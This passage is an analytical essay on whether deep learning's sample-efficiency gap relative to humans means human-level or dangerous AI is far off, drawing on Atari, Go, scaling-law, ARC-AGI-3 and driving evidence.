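Most sceptics defend only some of these steps. Lake and colleagues, for instance, expected neural networks to improve by borrowing from human cognition. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to defending them all. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong essay, Bouchard concludes that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the efficiency gap.

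### How far the first systems were behind people

Lake and colleagues illustrate the first premise with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN program played it for 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player with about two hours of practice. Two of the researchers watched a two-minute video of expert play and matched the professional's average within 20 minutes. An improved DQN reached only 46% of the professional's score after 231 hours, though it later reached 83%.

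Other games show similar gaps. According to calculations in the LessWrong essay, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of self-play, while a person can become competitive in less than a year.

For language, Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), a difference he calls close to a million-fold. The ratio is 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for 100 trillion, so a million is near the top of his range.

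These comparisons leave out what people already know when they start. In a 2018 experiment described in the LessWrong essay, Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game to hide cues people rely on, such as which objects look dangerous and which surfaces look climbable. When they hid the main cues about objects together, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. Removing most of these cues hardly affected a learning program on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used them. Earlier experience or inborn expectations therefore account for at least a factor of ten in people's advantage in that game.

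Lake and colleagues think a machine needs a head start like a person's to learn as quickly, but they take no firm position on how much of that head start is inborn and how much is learned in childhood.

Some defenders of deep learning treat evolution as the human equivalent of training on a huge dataset. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at three gigabytes (its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, come to only 0.75 gigabytes), whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could still have produced a good learning procedure and good reward signals, with the detailed learning happening in each lifetime.

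The result also depends on whether sight counts as data. The LessWrong essay estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes, roughly 15 times the information in one of the largest openly documented text collections for training. Patel allows only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses, which still leaves people about a thousand times as efficient. He points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people learn well. That is a good reply to the 15-fold figure, but blind people still explore the world and find out at once when they have made a mistake, unlike a network trained on a fixed collection of text.

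Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested a fairer comparison in a comment on the LessWrong essay. It would pit a person learning to drive against a general learning program that had already spent the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. He argued that no existing program could then learn in 30 hours to drive a real car as well as a person does. If one could, companies would have used it instead of collecting millions of miles of driving data. The essayist agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

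The first premise is therefore true, but the largest ratios exaggerate how much worse the learning algorithms are, because they compare a person who already knows a great deal with a network that starts from random weights.

### Whether deep learning has to need so much

The fifty-fold fall in compute from ELF OpenGo to KataGo shows how misleading first versions can be about the compute a task needs. But the second premise is about experience, which in Go means games played, and the number of games fell far less. Go therefore gives much weaker evidence against the premise than the fifty-fold figure suggests.

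KataGo isn't strong evidence for the premise either. Wu wanted to save computation, and playout cap randomization was designed to produce more games. A project that tried to minimise the number of games might have needed fewer.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo himself, credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in compute, slightly less than Wu's own figure. He adds that with AI coding tools, a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. His example shows how quickly a method can become affordable, but not that it can learn from less experience. Wu instead concludes that AlphaZero's general method succeeds without game-specific additions, but that such additions are still far from obsolete.

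Wu's conclusion fits an earlier argument by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) describes the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of its built-in algorithms, forms of representation and knowledge, together with its experience. AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in the tree search, the filters that treat a pattern alike anywhere on the board, the rules and the board's symmetries, although DeepMind presented the program as a blank slate. Marcus takes its success as evidence for building in the right structure, and he suspects that DeepMind's Atari program, which had much less built-in structure, would have failed at Go.

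Later programs have confirmed some of his claims and weakened others:

- Marcus thought that one system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs. MuZero handled both, as Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, notes. But it still had a built-in tree search, and DeepMind trained it separately for each game.
- He would have been "astonished" if a Go program without convolution, or something similar, had learned as well in comparable time. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to about the level of top human players with roughly the compute of KataGo's 2019 run. A transformer also applies the same weights at every point of the board, though, so it may count as something similar.
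- He expected that a program might have to start again from scratch for a different board size. KataGo uses one network for all sizes from 9×9 to 19×19, but it practised on each of them.

In a related challenge, Lake and colleagues point out that a good Go player can adapt to a doughnut-shaped board, or to rules under which the first capture wins, without relearning the game. KataGo doesn't meet this challenge, because its flexibility across board sizes comes from practice. Its trouble with *Igo Hatsuyoron* 120 suggests that it would also struggle with much less familiar variants.

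Marcus admits that his case for building more knowledge into AI in general is weaker than his criticism of the blank-slate claim, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of knowledge help across many problems. The KataGo ablations tested this for one game. Built-in knowledge produced real gains, but smaller ones than general methods did.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in ways of discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. KataGo's ladder inputs go against this advice, but they helped. Sutton could reply that such gains matter less as computation grows, and KataGo's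 later rise in strength did come with far more computation. Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, won through both massive search and expert knowledge of chess, and such a mixture can be the best available method for years.

Sutton's lesson, however, is about computation and doesn't by itself rebut an argument about experience. A Go program can use more computation to generate more games, but a system that learns from medical records can't use it to produce more patients. More computation may still help that system learn more from the records it has, but how much more has to be measured.

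For language models there is a partial answer. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the prediction error of models of many sizes, in a study known as Chinchilla:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no amount of either can remove. The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. In an infinitely large model, the parameter term would be zero. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the loss, so the model could reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

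Patel rounds this to ten and infers that people must be on a different curve, because they are thousands to millions of times as efficient. The limit is higher for models smaller than this optimum, and many are smaller because companies want them to be cheap to run. If the parameter term were three times the data term, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 140 times less data. That is still below Patel's range, and it extrapolates the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. Larger networks alone are unlikely to explain human efficiency, although *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* counts the brain's size among the main reasons for it.

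Other methods reduce the need for data. The LessWrong essay reports that training on the same text up to four times can work almost as well as having four times as much text. It also describes how Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones and added these to the training data. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. Companies had little reason to use such methods while new text was cheap. Like EfficientZero, the second method uses extra computation to get more out of each example.

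Atari provides better evidence against the second premise. EfficientZero needed about 500 times less play than DQN for comparable results, a far larger reduction than any measured in Go. But according to the LessWrong essay, people still beat EfficientZero V2 and every other deep-learning program in its comparison on nine of the 26 games, including Frostbite. In Private Eye, a game with rare rewards, EfficientZero V2 scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. Most of these nine games require exploration or long plans, while the programs do best in games where the score changes often.

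Sceptics can reply that average scores hide the kind of learning people are best at. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this a fundamental problem, but he also discussed how to improve generalisation, so he does not treat it as a permanent limit.

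The second premise thus depends on what counts as deep learning. It is plausible if the term covers only networks that have a fixed design and learn by adjusting weights that start out random. Lake and colleagues doubt that such networks could acquire human-like starting knowledge from any amount of data, because this might require changes to the design, which researchers had to make by hand. But researchers do make such changes, and the results are still generally called deep learning. In that wider sense, the Atari results show that deep learning can come to need much less experience.

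### Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them. He argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a system with unlimited experience could become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle new ones. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's victories are weak evidence of its intelligence.

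Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, puzzles that people find easy and that a program can't solve from memory. The third version tests learning directly. Shortly before its release, the organisers wrote in their report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that they hoped its scores would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of up to 64×64 cells and has to find out what each action does and how to win. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels in total, plus 55 games the organisers use for their own tests and 55 for a competition.

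The score depends on how many actions the system takes. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is the upper-median number for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. If h is 10 and the system takes 100 actions, it scores 1% for that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as the human figure loses three quarters of the credit.

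An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first. If a game has five levels and a system completes only the first three at the human pace, its score is (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions to complete those levels, it scores 10%. A low score can therefore mean that the system left levels unfinished, completed levels slowly, or both.

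The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the April revision of the benchmark paper. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported much higher scores in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026):

| Model and test | Score | Actions relative to the human figure, if equally efficient on every level and none unfinished (calculated) |
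|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the March release | 0.5% | 14x |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 1.8x |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3x |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, provider's harness | 99.9% | 1.0x |

A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and manages the model's memory. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, because the second harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. With either score, a sceptic who relied on the March scores would have had to give up that evidence within six months.

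The formula counts only actions in the game, not the computation between them or anything the model learned beforehand. This is like counting games of Go but not playouts. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* separates systems that run offline on one GPU for nine hours from those that can use the largest commercial models without limit, because their resources differ so much. A high score shows that a system can learn a new game from few actions, but not that it reached this ability efficiently.

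Sceptics can also say that developers trained their models on many similar games, which would fit Patel's view that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data rather than more efficient learning. The scores alone can't show whether this is true. Poor perception may also explain some of the early failures, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* suggests in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If so, the March scores understated how well the models could learn once they recognised what was on the grid.

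*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general objection to Chollet's approach that a benchmark built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle. The low scores in March were therefore weak evidence that models couldn't learn new things, and the high scores in September are weak evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar job in an office or a laboratory.

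The September scores still count against the second premise, because people also use years of earlier experience when they meet a new game. On that fairer comparison, at least one deep-learning system now needs about as many actions as people, or somewhat more, in a class of unfamiliar tasks. The premise now holds only for this general background, which a model needs far more data to acquire than a child does.

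### Cheap experience outside games

Go provides almost no evidence on the third premise, because its rules provide a perfect simulator. Marcus recognized this limitation early, writing that games in which both players see everything are especially suited to brute force and large amounts of data. By contrast, the strategy game Civilization adds uncertainty and trade-offs between many goals, and Diplomacy requires forming alliances with people. He concluded that AlphaZero's methods might well work for other two-player games with full information and no chance, but not necessarily for anything else.

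Some important tasks do resemble Go in this respect. A computer can check answers to many mathematical problems and run tests on code, so a language model can practise on them without a person judging each attempt. Companies now use this form of reinforcement learning widely. Attacks on computer systems partly fit too, since a program can practise them on copies of the software and find out at once whether they work.

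Even there, practice is less informative than in Go. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the policy a better target at every move, and KataGo got 361 ownership labels from each finished game. A language model may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Longer tasks provide even less information per token, since an attempt of 16 million tokens with a single yes-or-no result at the end still gives at most one bit.

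Patel adds that a model can learn this way only if it already succeeds sometimes. Companies therefore pay experts to demonstrate tasks and write grading rules, and he says each skill takes at least hundreds of people. Companies can buy this experience, but it costs more than self-play. Patel notes that the firms supplying it earn billions of dollars a year.

A system can sometimes learn a simulator when no exact one exists. Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play of Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and build tools. It learned to predict how the screen would change after each action, then practised in the simulated game those predictions produced. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it was the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without any practice in the real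 game. Earlier methods used about 100 times as much recorded play and did substantially worse.

A central question in the debate is whether such practice counts as experience. Suppose AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of Go and had played 40 million in its own model. The number of real games it needed would have fallen by a factor of 400,000, although it had practised just as much. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, a reader who appears to be Byrnes argues that the 40 million would still matter for a comparison with people, who also rehearse in their heads but can't rehearse millions of games.

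The 40 million games would show that the program learned less from each game than a person does. But the third premise is about how much experience a system must collect from the world, so the relevant count is the 100 real games. A learned simulator can replace scarce experience with computation if its predictions are good enough.

Driving shows how hard that condition can be to meet. The LessWrong essay reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and that the company also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. Tesla has collected about ten billion miles from customers who supervise its software. Each car can benefit from what all the others recorded, which no human driver can do. But the cars had to be on the road before they could record anything, and a simulator may lack the rare events that cause accidents. Even with a perfect simulator,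 KataGo missed the ring attack because its self-play hardly ever produced the relevant positions.

Experience is even scarcer when each attempt takes months, when failure is expensive, or when people disagree about what counts as success. Running a company, planning a long clinical trial and negotiating a treaty have at least two of these features. A model can read about such work, but that isn't the same as practising it. So the third premise holds for many important tasks but fails as a claim about nearly all of them, since some of the exceptions, including software, have large effects on everything else.

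### Whether competence needs efficient learning

Chollet's definition of intelligence is a problem for the fourth premise. He distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it and accepts that enough experience can produce high skill without much intelligence in his sense. A system could therefore learn inefficiently, and be unintelligent by his measure, but still be very good at dangerous tasks. Defending the premise requires an additional reason why inefficient learners can't get enough experience to be dangerous.

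Cost is one possible reason, but it is a much weaker one because models can be copied. A person's training serves a single career, whereas a company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it can afford. Suppose a person practises for 1,000 hours and then works for 80,000. A model that needs 100,000 times as much practice requires 100 million hours. If its copies work for a total of eight billion hours, the ratio of practice to work is the same as the person's. Patel accepts this point, although he has described the efficiency gap in stronger terms than almost anyone. He thinks companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

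KataGo is a small example, since none of the people who run it on a home computer have to repeat its training.

Pretraining, or learning from large collections of existing text, images and other data before any specific task, can also replace experience. The LessWrong essay notes that a leading language model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. Most of the learning happened earlier, just as a child who hears the word "zebra" already knows what animals and stripes are. Patel objects that adding a lasting skill still takes far more expert examples than an educated person would need. Both observations can be true because current systems are much better at picking something up within one session than at learning it through permanent changes to the model.

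A stronger defence of the fourth premise is that copied skill fails in new situations. If a job changes every week, a company can't collect examples fast enough, and a million copies of the same model all lack the same knowledge. Patel considers software engineering such a job and would bet that overall demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that people keep an advantage where a task changes faster than models can learn it and where automating it costs more than the wages it would save. It predicts rapid automation elsewhere, even if models remain 100 times less efficient than people.

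This defence protects some human jobs, but it doesn't rule out danger, because an attacker can choose the tasks. A system that is excellent at finding flaws in common software could do great damage without being able to run a hospital, and it could try the same attack on many targets and succeed on only a few. Nor does it have to be robust. KataGo loses to a trick that amateurs can learn, but it still beats professionals in ordinary games. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "general" in the premise. Narrower competence may be enough for serious harm, and it is most likely to come first in tasks that systems can practise most easily.

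Defenders can limit their claim to general competence. A system that learns slowly from real experience might never take over the many roles that keep a society running, since these involve local knowledge, people and slow feedback. This claim is more plausible, but it assumes that learning methods stay as they are. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. AI research runs largely on computers, where experiments are easier to repeat than in most fields, although large ones are expensive. Patel leaves open whether systems without human-level efficiency can find the missing ideas.

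The gap alone settles little, since Byrnes and Bouchard both think that current methods lack something fundamental but draw different conclusions. Bouchard takes this as evidence that human-level AI is far away. Byrnes expects that much better algorithms exist and guesses that someone who had them could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, today's inefficiency is a warning that a new idea could remove the need for large data centres. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* rejects both conclusions. It argues that most ways of learning from less data use more computation, and that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer card.

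The history of Go suggests that, in Byrnes's scenario, the compute needed for a new learning method might fall as quickly as it did for AlphaZero, especially if the method's inventors, like DeepMind, had left simple improvements unexplored. But it is not evidence of how long the method would take to discover, or of whether it exists.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Systems that learn by current methods will probably remain weak for some time at tasks in which practice is slow or expensive, success is hard to check, and little that they learned elsewhere carries over. This is some reason to doubt that they will soon be able to do everything people do, but much less reason to doubt that they can become dangerous at tasks a computer can simulate or check. Even this narrower argument fails if someone finds a way for systems to learn much more from each example.
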